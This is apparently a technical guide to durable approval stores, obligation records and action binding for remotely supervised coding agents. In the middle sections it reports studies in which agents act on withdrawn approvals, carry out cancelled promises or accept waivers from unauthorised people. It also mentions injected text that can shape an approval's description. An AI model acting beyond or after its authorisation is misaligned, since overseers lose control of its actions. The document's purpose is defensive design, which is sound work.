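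Osmani doesn't try to remember it all, and he says that nobody with ten sessions has time to scroll through each one. He asks every agent to report, in a fixed format, what changed, what comes next, what the risks are and what it needs from him. The last question is probably worth copying for anyone with more than two agents. But the agent answers from its working context, so if a compaction has removed the promise about the slow tests, the report will omit it too, and nothing will appear to be outstanding.

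### Keeping everything

The full text of a session can be kept, since storage is cheap and compaction need not destroy anything. In Inspect, a framework for testing models, compaction changes only the model's input, and the agent retains the complete history, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. Claude Code continuously saves a transcript on the host, and Anthropic lets developers who build on its software copy transcripts to their own storage, so the transcripts survive if the machine is lost. Tools such as `tmux` keep the terminal session itself running on a remote machine after the user disconnects.

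Transcripts are worth keeping. In *Your agent sessions are more important than your Git history*, Juri points out that the code shows what an agent did and the version history shows when, but often only the session shows why. The session also contains dead ends and corrections. Juri is building a product that captures sessions, but the argument doesn't depend on that product.

A transcript records events, though, so the reader has to work out from them what is pending. Here is how the database session might look to someone who opens it that evening.

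| Entry in the transcript | What the reader still has to find out |
|---|---|
| 14:00, person: "Don't touch the billing tables" | Did a later message lift or narrow the ban? |
| 14:01, agent: "I'll rerun the slow tests before merging" | Did it run them, did they pass, and did the code change afterwards? |
| 14:31, agent asks to install a package | Did anyone answer, or did the agent find another way? |
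| 16:20, agent runs `git push`, with no result | Did the push reach the repository? |

The first three questions depend on whether something happened later. One matching entry can show that it did, but to establish that the slow tests never ran, the reader has to go through everything after 14:01, which could be thousands of lines. The reader can't answer the fourth question from the transcript at all.

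A model could read the log faster than a person, but deciding which instructions a text contains takes judgement. When Salle and colleagues had a model from a different family check their coding sessions, the share of constraints counted as lost rose from 19% to 24.5%. Those models only had to compare a list of constraints with a summary, which is easier than working out what is still pending from an afternoon's log.

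Giving the agent its own transcript doesn't reliably solve this either, because an agent that has lost an instruction has no particular reason to look for it. Salle and colleagues saved the full conversation to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. On tasks that required agents to reproduce published research, two of the models scored about the same as before, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The experiment isn't a direct test, since it measured task scores and not whether the agents kept to their instructions.

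Finding the right transcript can also be hard. Claude Code's session list shows each past session's name or summary, time since last activity, git branch and file size. These details help a person find a conversation they remember, but they don't show whether a question is still unanswered. If two terminals resume the same session, their messages are interleaved in one transcript. Claude Code also deletes old transcripts after a set period, even if they contain unfinished work.

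A transcript is enough to answer questions about the past, such as why the agent chose one library over another or which command removed a file. It is also enough for a short session with one person who stays until the end, because everything outstanding is in the last few messages and that person will read them before closing the window. A programmer who spends twenty minutes fixing a test with an agent doesn't need a separate record of pending work, and a forgotten promise to tidy up a comment does little harm.

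A persistent terminal session stops being enough once a decision has to outlast the process that requested it, pass to a colleague, or compete for attention with questions from other sessions. The terminal keeps the question on a screen, but the person still has to remember which screen. At that point the program should store the question itself, with the name of whoever has to answer it, so that nobody has to reconstruct it from the conversation.

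## Keeping approvals and obligations as system state

The alternative is a small database, separate from the agent and the terminal, that holds every approval request and obligation until someone settles it. When an agent asks for permission, the program that controls its tools writes the request to this database before notifying anyone. The terminal, phone and browser all display the same entry, and an answer from any of them updates it. If the terminal closes or a compaction drops part of the conversation, the request remains open in the database.

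### Why OpenClaw's developers wanted a database

The most detailed first-hand case for such a store comes from the developers of OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email. Their design note, *Multi-surface operator approvals*, lists the problems with keeping pending approvals in the memory of a running process. A settled approval disappeared from memory after 15 seconds, so a link opened later had nothing to show. The first of two answers won only if both reached the same process. Some settings approved a request when it timed out. After a user answered on one device, copies of the request in other chat apps could still look pending.

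The developers propose storing requests in one table in SQLite, a database that lives in a single file. Each request gets a permanent ID and a web page, and users can read and answer the same entry from any authorised screen. If a notification fails, the recorded decision stands, and any of those screens can retrieve it. The messaging service QQ gives the developers no way to edit or delete a request they have sent, so an outdated button there shows the true status only after someone taps it.

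Happier's *Human-in-the-loop approvals from your phone* argues for the same thing from the user's side. It puts approvals in an inbox that lists what needs attention, instead of in a pop-up that disappears. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, also recommends storing pending approvals so they survive a dropped connection.

All three sources come from people who build such systems, and none reports how many approvals went missing before or after the change. The design note is still good evidence that the problems are real, because its developers describe faults in their own product.

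### The approval record

The fields below are based mostly on OpenClaw's table. The example is a request to apply a migration, a scripted change to a database's structure.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ID | A-17 | Every screen and every retry refers to the same request |
| Action | Apply migration 0042 to the customer database | States what the person is deciding |
| Requested by | The agent in session 5, on the programmer's laptop | Shows where the action would run |
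| Who may decide | The programmer, then the colleague on call | Gives the request an owner |
| Basis | The database is at version 41 | Lists facts that must still hold when the action runs |
| Asked and expires | 18:02 and 20:00 | Sets how long the request or approval lasts |
| Status | Pending | Shows where the request stands |
| Decision | Empty until someone answers | Keeps who decided what, when and on which device |
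| Used at | Empty until the action starts | Prevents a second run |
| Result and reason | Empty until the request ends | Separates a timeout from a refusal or an error |

OpenClaw's table stores a safe description of the command for the reviewer, while the executable command stays in the process's memory. This keeps passwords out of the database, but the command is lost if the process crashes. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for company systems, instead saves the complete call, including its parameters, so the system can continue from the same point. A team that chooses this design has to protect the store as carefully as the credentials in it.

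An approval can be in one of seven states.

| State | Meaning | Can change to |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has decided yet | Approved, refused, expired, withdrawn |
| Approved | A person has allowed the action, but it has no confirmed result | Executed, failed, expired, withdrawn |
| Refused | A person or a rule has said no | Final |
| Expired | Time ran out before a decision, or before the action started | Final |
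| Withdrawn | The agent no longer needs the action, or someone cancelled the request or approval | Final |
| Executed | The action ran and the program confirmed its effect | Final |
| Failed | The action started but didn't take effect | Final |

Only a pending request can be approved, so a late tap can't approve one that has expired. The agent has to ask again, which gives the person a current description to judge. An approval can expire or be withdrawn only before the program fills in "used at". After that, the action is under way and only its result can change the status.

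OpenClaw's design has the first five states under slightly different names. It records the use of an approval in a separate field, so that using the approval doesn't erase the decision. "Executed" and "failed" are worth adding so that someone who approved a migration can check later whether it ran.

### The obligation record

Research on multi-agent systems, in which several programs cooperate by exchanging messages, has long had a notation for obligations. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) gives the standard form of a commitment:

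C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

The debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent (the result) if the antecedent (the condition) holds. The agent's promise about the slow tests is written as C(agent, programmer, the code is ready to merge, the slow tests have passed). Until the code is ready to merge, the agent has no obligation to get the slow tests to pass, so a reminder would be unnecessary.

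This form also lets a program work out a commitment's status from recorded events, so nobody has to read the correspondence to decide whether a promise was kept. *Tosca* (2017) illustrates this with a purchase. A merchant's quote creates a commitment to ship the goods if the customer pays within ten units of time. If the customer doesn't pay, the commitment expires and nobody is at fault. If the customer pays, the merchant has five units to ship. Shipping on time discharges the commitment, and missing the deadline violates it.

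Here is an obligation that goes with the migration:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Debtor | The agent in session 5 |
| Creditor | The programmer |
| Condition | Migration 0042 has run |
| Result | The slow tests pass on the changed database |
| Deadline | 30 minutes after the condition holds |
| Evidence | Empty until there is a test report |
| Status | Open |
| History | Who created or changed the entry, and when |

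An open obligation can become discharged, waived or breached, and all three states are final. It is discharged when the store has evidence of the result, waived when the creditor no longer requires it, and breached when the deadline passes without that evidence. If the creditor still wants the tests after a breach, the program opens a new obligation linked to the old one, which keeps a record that the agent missed the first deadline.

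The agent's statement that the tests passed shouldn't be enough to close the obligation. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent submits evidence of the work it did, and the agent that delegated the work checks that evidence against an agreed criterion before closing the commitment. For the slow tests, the program can read the report directly from the test system.

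*Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) lets a debtor defer an obligation only if policy allows it and the entry names an owner, a condition and a strictly later deadline, so "I'll do it later" does not qualify.

A ban such as "don't touch the billing tables" fits this record badly because it has no result to wait for. It belongs in a deny rule, which the program can enforce.

### Who may waive an obligation

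Agents can keep these records themselves, but they often make mistakes about who has the right to cancel a promise. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested this with 1,440 scripted workplace chats. In a typical chat, the assistant promises Alice that it will book a room once the agenda is final, and someone later tells it not to bother. Only Alice, someone she has named, or someone company policy authorises can release the assistant from the promise, so a manager can't do it just because they outrank her.

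Some models carried out promises that the creditor or her delegate had already cancelled. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, did so in 53% of such runs. The rate rose to 74% when the researchers showed it a note that correctly stated what it owed and to whom, because the note still listed the commitment as open after the cancellation. A record with an outdated status can therefore lead to more errors than no record.

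The researchers then let five models keep their own ledger, with a status for each promise. Gemma's rate fell to 4%. But when someone with no right to cancel a promise tried to, the models recorded the cancellation in 42% to 85% of runs. A paragraph explaining who may cancel a promise reduced this to zero for gpt-6-luna, but Llama-3.1-8B still recorded these cancellations in 68% of runs.

The chats were synthetic, so these percentages may not carry over to a real office. But they show that the records need a rule about who can change them, and that some models won't apply it reliably. The store should enforce the rule by accepting a waiver only from the creditor's own account or from someone the creditor or policy has authorised. The agent can propose a waiver, but it shouldn't be able to put one into effect.

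### Rules for the store

An action that needs a person's approval may run only with an approval that is still valid. The program that runs the action has to check for one and treat a missing record as a refusal, as *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents, does. An approval also shouldn't bypass the other checks. In *Right to History* (2026), an approved action goes through all the checks again, because the agent's permissions may have changed while the action waited. A marker on the action prevents the system from asking the person twice.

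Giving the agent access to the store doesn't replace this check. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gave agents tasks in which someone withdrew an approval, or a fact behind it changed, partway through. The instructions said to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. When the agents got no sign that these no longer held, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. A direct notice cut these to one and zero. When the agents instead had a tool for looking up the status, GPT used it after the approval or fact had changed in 34 runs and made two unauthorised changes. Sonnet did so in only 12 runs and made 22 unauthorised changes. The program should therefore notify the agent when an approval changes, and block the action whether or not the agent reacts.

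Each approval allows one execution. Before starting the action, the program fills in "used at" in a single database operation that can succeed for only one process. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a retry or a second worker then finds the approval already used, and it stays used even if the program crashes right afterwards. An approved action may therefore never run, and the person may have to approve it again. For a payment or a migration, that is much better than running the action twice. ConnectOnion, which builds agent tools, applies the same principle to a narrow permission to start Codex. The permission covers one use, and a different tool or a later Codex call needs new permission.

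Every open item needs an owner who can act on it. In OpenClaw's design, the system refuses a request immediately if it can't find a route to any reviewer. Obligations need a similar rule, because a session that has ended can't run tests. When a session closes, the program can pass any open obligations to the person who started the session.

A restart must not lose anything, but it doesn't have to resume the work. OpenClaw's design cancels pending requests on restart and records the restart as the reason. It keeps settled entries for 30 days, so someone who opens an old link can see what happened. Deadlines also have to survive a restart. OpenClaw stores each one as a clock time and checks it whenever someone reads or answers the request, so a timer that fails to fire on a sleeping laptop can't extend an approval.

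### How a workflow pauses and resumes

A durable workflow also lets the work itself continue after a long wait. The system saves each completed step, stops running the program while it waits, and resumes from the saved point when an answer arrives.

In Cloudflare's example, a workflow checks the amount of an expense claim, calls `waitForApproval()` with a seven-day limit, and processes the claim after someone approves it. No agent has to run in the meantime, and Cloudflare says waits can last for months. A reminder goes out after four hours and an escalation after 24, but only if the workflow is still waiting.

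The token-based workflow from AWS does the same job with a different division of labour.

| | Cloudflare Workflows | AWS Step Functions |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | The code calls `waitForApproval()` | A step issues a token and waits |
| Returning the answer | The agent's approve or reject method, with the workflow's ID | The approval application sends the token back with success or failure |
| Running out of time | The code after the wait decides what happens | The workflow's error rules choose an escalation or a safe default |
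| Recording who decided | The developer adds an audit table | The developer adds the reviewer's identity and reasons from the approval application's logs |

Cloudflare's arrangement is probably easier for a small team because the waiting and the timeout are ordinary code in one place. AWS's arrangement suits a company whose reviewers use a separate application. In both cases, the developer has to record who made the decision.

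A durable wait also doesn't guarantee a correct list on the phone. In Cloudflare's sample code, the workflow manages the wait, but the screen shows a separate list kept in the agent's state. An item leaves that list only when someone approves or rejects it. If the seven-day wait expires, the workflow ends, but the item appears to stay on the screen with a working "Approve" button. The sample is meant to teach the basics and is simple to fix, but it shows why a screen should read its list from the store instead of keeping a copy.

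Cloudflare has another method for code that the model writes. When the code reaches a call that needs approval, the system saves the call and stops the code. After approval, the system reruns the code from the beginning. Calls that had already finished return their saved results instead of running again, and then the approved call runs. Without the saved results, a script that created one GitHub issue and then asked to create another would create the first one twice.

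*Agent-First Tool API* gives the agent an ID for the pending request and lets it work on other tasks until the answer arrives.

### A migration requested at 18:02

Suppose an agent on a programmer's laptop asks to apply migration 0042, and the programmer leaves for the day. The approval request is in a store on a small server that stays on. OpenClaw keeps its approvals on the machine that runs the commands, which is simpler, but a store on the laptop would become unreachable as soon as the laptop went to sleep.

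| Time | Event | Approval A-17 | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:02 | The agent asks, and the programmer's phone gets a notification | Pending until 20:00, based on version 41 | O-1: the programmer owes the team a decision by 20:00 (open). O-2: the agent owes the programmer a passing test run after the migration (open, not yet due) |
| 18:10 | The laptop sleeps | Pending | No change |
| 18:40:05 | The programmer taps "Apply the migration", and the connection drops before the phone gets a reply | Approved by the programmer, from the phone | O-1 discharged |
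| 18:40:09 | The phone reconnects and sends the tap again | No change | No change |
| 19:15 | The laptop wakes, and the program confirms version 41 and starts the migration | Approved, used at 19:15 | No change |
| 19:16 | The migration finishes | Executed | O-2 due by 19:46 |
| 19:31 | The slow tests pass | No change | O-2 discharged, with the test report |

The second tap does nothing because the server records an answer only if the request is still pending. In simplified form, following OpenClaw's design, the database command is:

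```
UPDATE approvals
SET status = 'approved', decided_by = 'programmer'
WHERE id = 'A-17' AND status = 'pending' AND expires_at > now
```

The first tap changes one row. When the second tap arrives, no row matches, so the server reads the entry, finds the same decision and reports success. The phone shows "Approved at 18:40". This operation is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect.

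If the second message were a refusal from another device, the server would reply that the approval had already been recorded. The programmer could still withdraw the approval before 19:15.

A crash during the migration needs more care. Suppose the laptop's battery dies at 19:15:30. After the restart, the program finds an approval with a "used at" time but no result. It must check the database rather than run the migration again. If the version is now 42, the program records the action as executed. If the version is still 41 and nothing has changed, it records a failure and the agent has to ask again. If the migration stopped halfway, a person has to inspect the database.

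With a terminal-only design, the question exists in the suspended process on the laptop, which the phone can't reach at 18:40. The tap is lost unless the relay stores it, and the programmer may go to dinner believing the migration has permission to run. If the process survives until 19:15, it reconnects and keeps waiting for an answer. If the battery runs out first, the question may disappear with the process.

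The duplicate tap could do worse damage with a home-made connection, which might type "y" into the terminal for each tap. If both taps arrive after the laptop wakes, the first approves the migration and the second approves whatever the agent asks next. Codeep avoids this by ignoring taps on requests that have already been answered, so a relay can handle duplicates without a permanent store. The relay still has no entry for the slow tests, so nobody would notice if the agent forgot them.

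The store lets the agent continue at 19:15 without asking the programmer again. It doesn't make the migration run any earlier, because the agent has to wait for the laptop to wake in either design. Running the agent in the cloud would save the other 35 minutes.

### When the facts change during the wait

Suppose a colleague applies another migration at 18:55, which brings the database to version 42. The programmer's approval is still recorded, but it was for an earlier version of the database. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) calls this a stale approval. A store can make the problem worse by keeping an approval long enough for it to become outdated.

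Peng and Wu give the example of a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. An agent asks to spend one more, and the request goes to a person. While that person is deciding, another agent spends the last credit. The first request was within the limit when the agent made it, but approving it now would bring the team's total to 11.

The program can check again just before it acts, or it can reserve the credit while the person decides. Checking again leaves the credit available to everyone else, but the person may spend time on an approval that the program then has to reject. A reservation keeps the credit available for the action if the person approves it, but one unanswered request can block other work for hours. For the migration, checking the version again is better, since few teams would freeze a database while waiting for an answer, but a reservation makes more sense for the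 last seat on a flight.

Peng and Wu tested a prototype with 256 competing operations, of which only 50 fitted within the budget. A simple program that checked the budget before acting allowed about 79 on average, while the prototype allowed exactly 50. The test used scripted database operations with no language model, so it shows that the mechanism works when many operations compete, but it doesn't measure how often real approvals go stale.

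Stale approvals occur in real products. Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code in which an approval failed to cover what ran. In five, something had changed after the approval, such as the content of an approved script. In the other 12, the action that ran didn't match the approved one, and the mismatch didn't depend on a later change. Santos-Grueiro also found that LangChain's approval component and OpenHands don't recheck the approval or outside conditions when the tool runs.

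In the migration example, the program would find version 42 at 19:15, withdraw the approval and create a new request that explains what changed. The program checks only the facts listed in the "basis" field. If the migration is safe only while the nightly backup is working, the program won't check the backup unless someone listed it.

### Promises that nobody records

An agent may promise to rerun the slow tests but never record that promise in the store. The store will then show nothing outstanding, which is more misleading than having no store, because people will trust what it shows.

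Wei and colleagues' results don't show how often this would happen. The researchers instructed the models to record every promise in a ledger, but wrote the entry for the tested promise themselves. The experiment therefore measured how well the models updated an existing record, not whether they would have created it.

The program can create the most important entries without the agent's help. Every approval request can open an obligation for the person who has to decide. A team rule can open a test obligation whenever an agent applies a migration. The program can also require a recent test report before merging, so that a forgotten promise to test can't let untested code into the main version.

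That leaves informal promises, such as "I'll tidy up the comments afterwards". A second model could read the agent's messages and suggest entries for any promises it finds. It would miss some and suggest others the agent never made, so the person should be able to dismiss a suggestion with one tap. If the list fills up with trivial promises, people will stop reading it, as they do with approval requests.

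### Complexity and failure

A store takes work to build and maintain. OpenClaw's developers divided their plan into five sets of code changes, with tests for simultaneous answers, restarts, expired requests and old chat messages. They also had to deal with existing settings that treat no answer as approval, which some users may rely on. The extra checking takes little time. Santos-Grueiro's prototype added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

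Someone with several agents running overnight could start with a single table of approvals and the conditional update, which prevent lost questions and duplicate answers. Obligations can come later, beginning with those the program can open and close automatically. A durable workflow is worth the effort when waits last days or pass between people, and most teams should probably use an existing one instead of writing their own.

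The store can also become a single point of failure. If it goes down, every agent that needs approval has to wait. Letting gated actions through during an outage would remove the protection when nobody can see what is pending. It is better to delay those actions and let agents continue with work that needs no approval. The stop button must reach the program without going through the store, so that it still works during an outage.

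Nguyen and colleagues argue that central coordination slows down groups of agents, and they have each agent track the commitments it makes to others. They object mainly to a central planner that has to reason about everyone's work. A table that receives 18 requests an hour won't slow anybody down. In a large company, though, one store per team would limit how many people an outage affects.

The store also can't control actions that bypass it. Peng and Wu's guarantee holds only if every relevant change passes through the controlled path. A colleague who edits the database by hand bypasses that path, and an agent with the database password can do the same. The program that checks approvals should hold the password instead of the agent, so that the agent can't apply the migration any other way.

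## Tying an approval to the exact action and the right person

When an answer comes back from the phone, the program that runs the action must verify that the person saw this exact action and was entitled to decide on it. Hossain and colleagues note that the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs. Action binding guards against this by making an approval valid only for the exact action shown on the screen.

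### From request to execution

Suppose an agent working on an online shop's server asks to run `python3 cleanup.py --older-than 90`, which deletes old temporary uploads. A program outside the agent can tie the approval to that exact command and the right person in four steps.

1. Put the action in a standard form.
2. Compute a fingerprint of that form.
3. Show the person what the fingerprint covers.
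4. Compute the fingerprint again just before execution, and run the action only if the two match.

The standard form might look like this, with a shortened, made-up code for the script's contents:

```
host:       shop-server
folder:     /srv/shop
program:    /usr/bin/python3
arguments:  ["cleanup.py", "--older-than", "90"]
script:     /srv/shop/cleanup.py, contents 7be2...
```

The fingerprint is a hash, a short code that a function such as SHA-256 computes from a text of any length. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different code, which makes comparison easy. But the hash depends only on the characters, not their meaning. An extra space in the command would change the fingerprint even though nothing important had changed, and the name `cleanup.py` would produce the same fingerprint for files in two different folders. The program therefore fills in full paths and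 writes the fields in a fixed order before computing the hash.

*CAVA* (Wang, 2026) goes further and proposes a fingerprint of what an action means. The same push to a repository can reach the system as a shell command, a library call or a click in a browser, and CAVA describes all three with the same fields, such as the operation, the target and whether it is reversible. In a test with 384 variants of 96 scenarios, it recognised rewritten actions that a comparison of raw text missed. However, the test compared CAVA with deliberately simple methods, and Wang's company, which sells the commercial version, kept its full command parser out of the public test.

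Recognising equivalent actions is useful for a deny rule, which should block a forbidden action however the agent writes it. Approvals are safer with exact matching, because if the program wrongly treats two actions as the same, it runs something nobody approved. Exact matching may treat equivalent actions as different, but then the person only has to answer one more request.

The third step is easy to get wrong. TYPO3's *ADR-132*, a design record from the developers of a web publishing system, describes a test screen that sent back only the ID of the run and the word "approve". The server could not check what the screen had displayed, so a person could approve an action that the screen had never shown. The developers moved the fingerprint calculation into one small component used by both the display and the check, because two separate versions could become inconsistent and compare different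 things. They also left the conversation and the step counters out of the fingerprint, because those change every round and would invalidate approvals unnecessarily.

In the fourth step, the program should compare the fingerprint in the same database operation that marks the approval as used. On TYPO3's main approval screen, the check ran before the system claimed the run, so the pending action could change in between. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a further precaution for commands on a connected machine. The system stores the full plan when it creates the request and later runs that stored plan, rather than relying on the agent to send the command again. It rejects the run if the command, folder, agent or session has changed by then.

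### A script that changes after approval

At 14:00, the request to run `cleanup.py` appears on the person's phone, with a preview of the 212 files it would delete from `uploads/tmp`. At 14:10, another agent tidying the project's folders edits one line of the script, changing its target from `uploads/tmp` to `uploads`. At 14:20, the person approves the request. The command is still the same, but it would now delete every product photo older than 90 days.

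A program that compares only the command's text would run the changed script. One that has also fingerprinted the script would detect the change, refuse to run the script, and ask for approval again with a new preview.

The script is only one of the things that determine what the command does.

| What to fingerprint | Change it would catch |
|---|---|
| Machine and user account | The agent has switched from the test server to the live one |
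| Folder | A script of the same name in another project |
| Full path of the program | A different version of Python |
| Exact arguments | 90 days has become 9 |
| Contents of the script | The edit at 14:10 |
| Other files it loads | A settings file now names a different folder |
| Environment variables it uses | The database address has changed |
| State of the target | The list of files to delete has grown |

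An approval in OpenClaw covers the folder, the exact arguments and, where they apply, the program's path and the environment. OpenClaw also tries to identify one script or other local file, and denies the run if that file changes after approval. If it can't identify exactly one file, it doesn't create an approved run. The developers call this protection "best-effort" because a script can load other files that OpenClaw doesn't track.

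Tracking every file a script uses may be impossible, since the script can decide which files to open while it runs. Instead, the program can save a copy of the script and its supporting files when it creates the approval request, and run that copy after approval. Later edits to the originals then don't affect what runs.

Saving a copy of the script doesn't fix which files it will delete, though, because more files will have passed the 90-day mark by the time someone answers. If the approved action is "delete these 212 files", with the list attached, files that pass the mark later aren't included. *Beyond Approved Actions* takes this approach by binding the approval to specific targets and results. A change in a target, a value or the relevant state invalidates the approval.

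Slides for a course at UT Austin apply the same idea to a quiz. The approval record lists the student, the opening and closing times, and a fingerprint of the questions. It also requires that the student has made no attempts and that the quiz is unpublished. If a teacher approved only "open the quiz", someone could replace the questions afterwards without invalidating the approval.

### Who describes the action

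A matching fingerprint doesn't help if the person read something other than the command it covers. If the agent writes "remove old temporary files" and the program ties the person's approval to the underlying command, nothing guarantees that the command matches the description.

Hossain and colleagues therefore use a trusted recorder, a program that captures the agent's actual tool calls, with their arguments and effects, and never reads the agent's own account. The approval screen and the program that blocks or runs the action both use this record.

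In the researchers' threat model, an outsider may control a document or email the agent opens, but can't change the user's restriction, the recorder or the final check. If the agent wrote the description, text from that document or email could influence what the reviewer sees. The screen can still show the agent's reason for the request, separate from the checked facts and under a label such as "The agent's explanation".

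A recorder can capture only the effects it can detect. Hossain and colleagues don't claim a guarantee for tools new to the recorder or for side effects it can't detect.

### The precedent in payments

Banks in Europe already have to tie payment approvals to a specific amount and payee, which *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls dynamic linking. Article 5 requires the bank to show the payer the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and the bank may accept it only for the original amount and payee. If someone confirms a payment of €40 to a plumber, the code won't work for a payment of €400 or for a different plumber.

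The rule does not require a particular technology. Its preamble (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) allows one-time passwords, digital signatures and other cryptographic methods, provided they meet the security requirements.

Even with only two fields to bind, it wasn't clear what counts as the payee. Someone asked the European Banking Authority whether a code could cover just a meaningful part of the payee's identifier. For an agent's action, the fingerprint should cover the whole value, because two addresses can share the same ending and hashing a complete path or email address takes no noticeable extra time.

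The payment analogy works well for the mechanism but less well for the person's decision. An amount and a payee describe a payment almost completely, and both fit on a phone screen. The effect of `python3 cleanup.py` depends on files, settings and the state of a server, most of which the person will never read. A payer also usually starts the payment and knows roughly what the amount and payee should be. An agent proposes its own actions, often hours after the person set the task, so the person may not know what to expect.

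Dynamic linking also doesn't stop people from approving payments they shouldn't make. If a fraudster has persuaded someone to pay the wrong recipient, that person will confirm the payment and the code will work. Action binding has the same limit, because it only makes sure that what runs is what the person approved, even if they approved a mistake.

### How far one "yes" reaches

An approval may apply once, for the rest of a session, or always. Michael and Roesner compare choices such as "Always", "Once" and "Never" to the permission settings on a mobile phone. Broader approvals save time, but they weaken the link between the approval and the exact action, because an approval can't contain the fingerprint of an action that doesn't exist yet.

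If an agent runs the cleanup script 20 times a day and the person taps "always" on Monday morning, that approval covers 100 runs by Friday evening, though the person has seen the preview for only one.

How much an "always" approval covers depends on what the system stores. In OpenClaw, a saved entry that names only a program allows every use of that program. An optional pattern can restrict the arguments, so that `python3 safe.py` runs without a prompt while `python3 other.py` doesn't. But the restriction has no effect if the list also contains a broader entry for `python3`. The saved entry also doesn't record the contents of `safe.py`, so it would still match after someone rewrote the file.

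On the chat service Matrix, OpenClaw offers approval choices as emoji reactions: a tick to allow once, a cross to deny and an infinity sign to allow always. Choosing the infinity sign takes no more effort than choosing the tick, though it may permit hundreds of later actions.

Systems can also widen a permission without the user's approval. Michael and Roesner found two research proposals that update the user's policy from individual decisions and provide no way to prevent or reverse the update. They object that a single decision may not apply to all future circumstances. Agent Approve (2026), which announces an approval app for iPhone and Apple Watch, presents remembered decisions as a convenient way for the developer to build a policy while working. That is reasonable if the person sees and confirms the rule.

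An approval "for this session" has no set length, because someone may reopen the session weeks later with the old permissions intact. An expiry time is easier to understand. Of the six proposals that clearly let users change permissions, two allow changes only between sessions, so users can't adjust permissions during a long run.

| Scope | What should stay fixed | When it should end | Suitable use |
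|---|---|---|---|
| Once | Everything in the fingerprint | After one run, or at a stated time | Sending, paying, publishing, permanent deletion |
| For this task | Program, arguments, folder and script contents | At a stated time, such as 18:00 | Running the same tests repeatedly |
| Always | As many of the same fields as possible | When the person removes it, or at a review date | Reading project files, other harmless routine work |

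With the script's contents fixed, a task-wide permission for `cleanup.py` would still have caught the edit at 14:10.

### The relay and the device

An approval tied to the exact action still has to come from the right person. In the simplest home-made setup, anyone who can post in the chat can answer the agent, so the program has to check which account replied. OpenClaw accepts approvals only from authorised users, but its developers warn that the approvals don't separate one user from another. Everyone who can authenticate counts as a trusted operator. That suits a person working alone better than a company where only the finance manager may approve payments.

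The relay between the phone and the host also needs protection, although encrypting it doesn't verify who is holding the phone. Anthropic encrypts the connection to its servers and uses several short-lived credentials, each for a single purpose, so a leaked credential gives limited access for a limited time. The user still has to trust Anthropic with the messages. Agent Approve says in a press release that its relay is end-to-end encrypted, which should mean that the company can't read the messages it carries.

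Device enrolment solves part of that problem by limiting access to registered devices. According to OpenAI's May 2026 documentation, pairing starts in the Codex app on the host computer, which displays a QR code. The user scans it with the phone, confirms the same account and workspace, and completes any extra sign-in steps the account requires. Because pairing starts at the computer, a stolen password alone shouldn't be enough to add a phone.

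Anthropic documents a stricter option, Trusted Devices, which is in beta and off by default. Once it is on, viewing or steering a new remote session requires an enrolled device and a sign-in no more than 18 hours old. A browser, phone or desktop app can enrol only shortly after a full sign-in. After 18 hours, the user confirms their presence with Face ID, Touch ID, Windows Hello or a passkey. The biometric check happens on the device, and Anthropic stores only the device's public key and basic details such as its name.

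The biometric check refreshes the sign-in but doesn't confirm individual approvals. If someone signs in at 09:00 and leaves the phone unlocked on a café table at 15:00, whoever picks it up can approve requests and send the agent new instructions without another check.

Trusted Devices also doesn't cover sessions that were already running when an organisation turned it on, so an administrator who enables it because of a specific worry should have people restart their sessions. Someone who loses a phone can remove it in their account settings, which revokes its access immediately. If they can't sign in, an administrator can sign them out everywhere and revoke all their devices.

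For the few approvals with serious consequences, the system can ask for a face or fingerprint scan at the moment of the decision. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) proposes combining this check with action binding. The device signs the exact action only after verifying the user, and someone outside the company can later check the signature. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, not an agreed standard, and anyone can submit one. The signature would also be reliable only if the phone displayed the action accurately, so the phone should compute the code it signs from the fields it shows instead of signing a code that a server sends it.

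### Lock screens, watches and number matching

Some products let a person approve from a locked phone or a watch. This is fast and may be enough for small, reversible requests. But a tap on a locked phone shows only that someone had the phone within reach. App developers can require the phone to be unlocked before a notification button works, and they should do this for the "allow" button.

A watch can offer better evidence of identity than a locked phone. With wrist detection on, an Apple Watch locks when its owner takes it off, so a tap on an unlocked one probably comes from the wearer. Its weakness is its small screen. Agent Approve says the watch shows the full command and its context, and one tap approves or denies it. A person could scroll through a long command, but the company gives no figures on how many people do, or how often people approve something they shouldn't.

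Login prompts have had a similar problem. Some people who received repeated requests for logins they hadn't started eventually tapped "approve", perhaps to make the requests stop. Number matching replaces that tap with a number that the person has to copy from the login screen into the app on their phone. Microsoft made this compulsory for push approvals in its Authenticator app in 2023. Someone who didn't start the login doesn't see the number, so a tap out of habit or annoyance no longer lets anyone in. Number matching doesn't prove that the login page is genuine, and its design alone doesn't show how many bad approvals it prevents.

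Number matching works because the number links two screens. If the person approving an agent's action has only a phone, copying a number from one part of its screen to another would slow them down without showing that they understood the request.

A closer equivalent is to have the person supply a detail of the action, for example by typing the amount of a payment or picking the recipient from three names. That would force them to look at the field where a mistake would do the most harm. They could still miss everything else, and if they had to do this for every request, they would soon do it mechanically. It is worth trying for payments and messages to outsiders, but its effect on agent approvals is untested.

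| Where the person answers | Evidence of who it is | What to offer |
|---|---|---|
| Locked phone | Someone can reach the phone | Refuse, or open the request |
| Unlocked watch | Probably the wearer | Refuse, or allow a short, reversible action |
| Unlocked phone, in the app | Someone has an unlocked, enrolled phone | Most approvals that fit on the screen |
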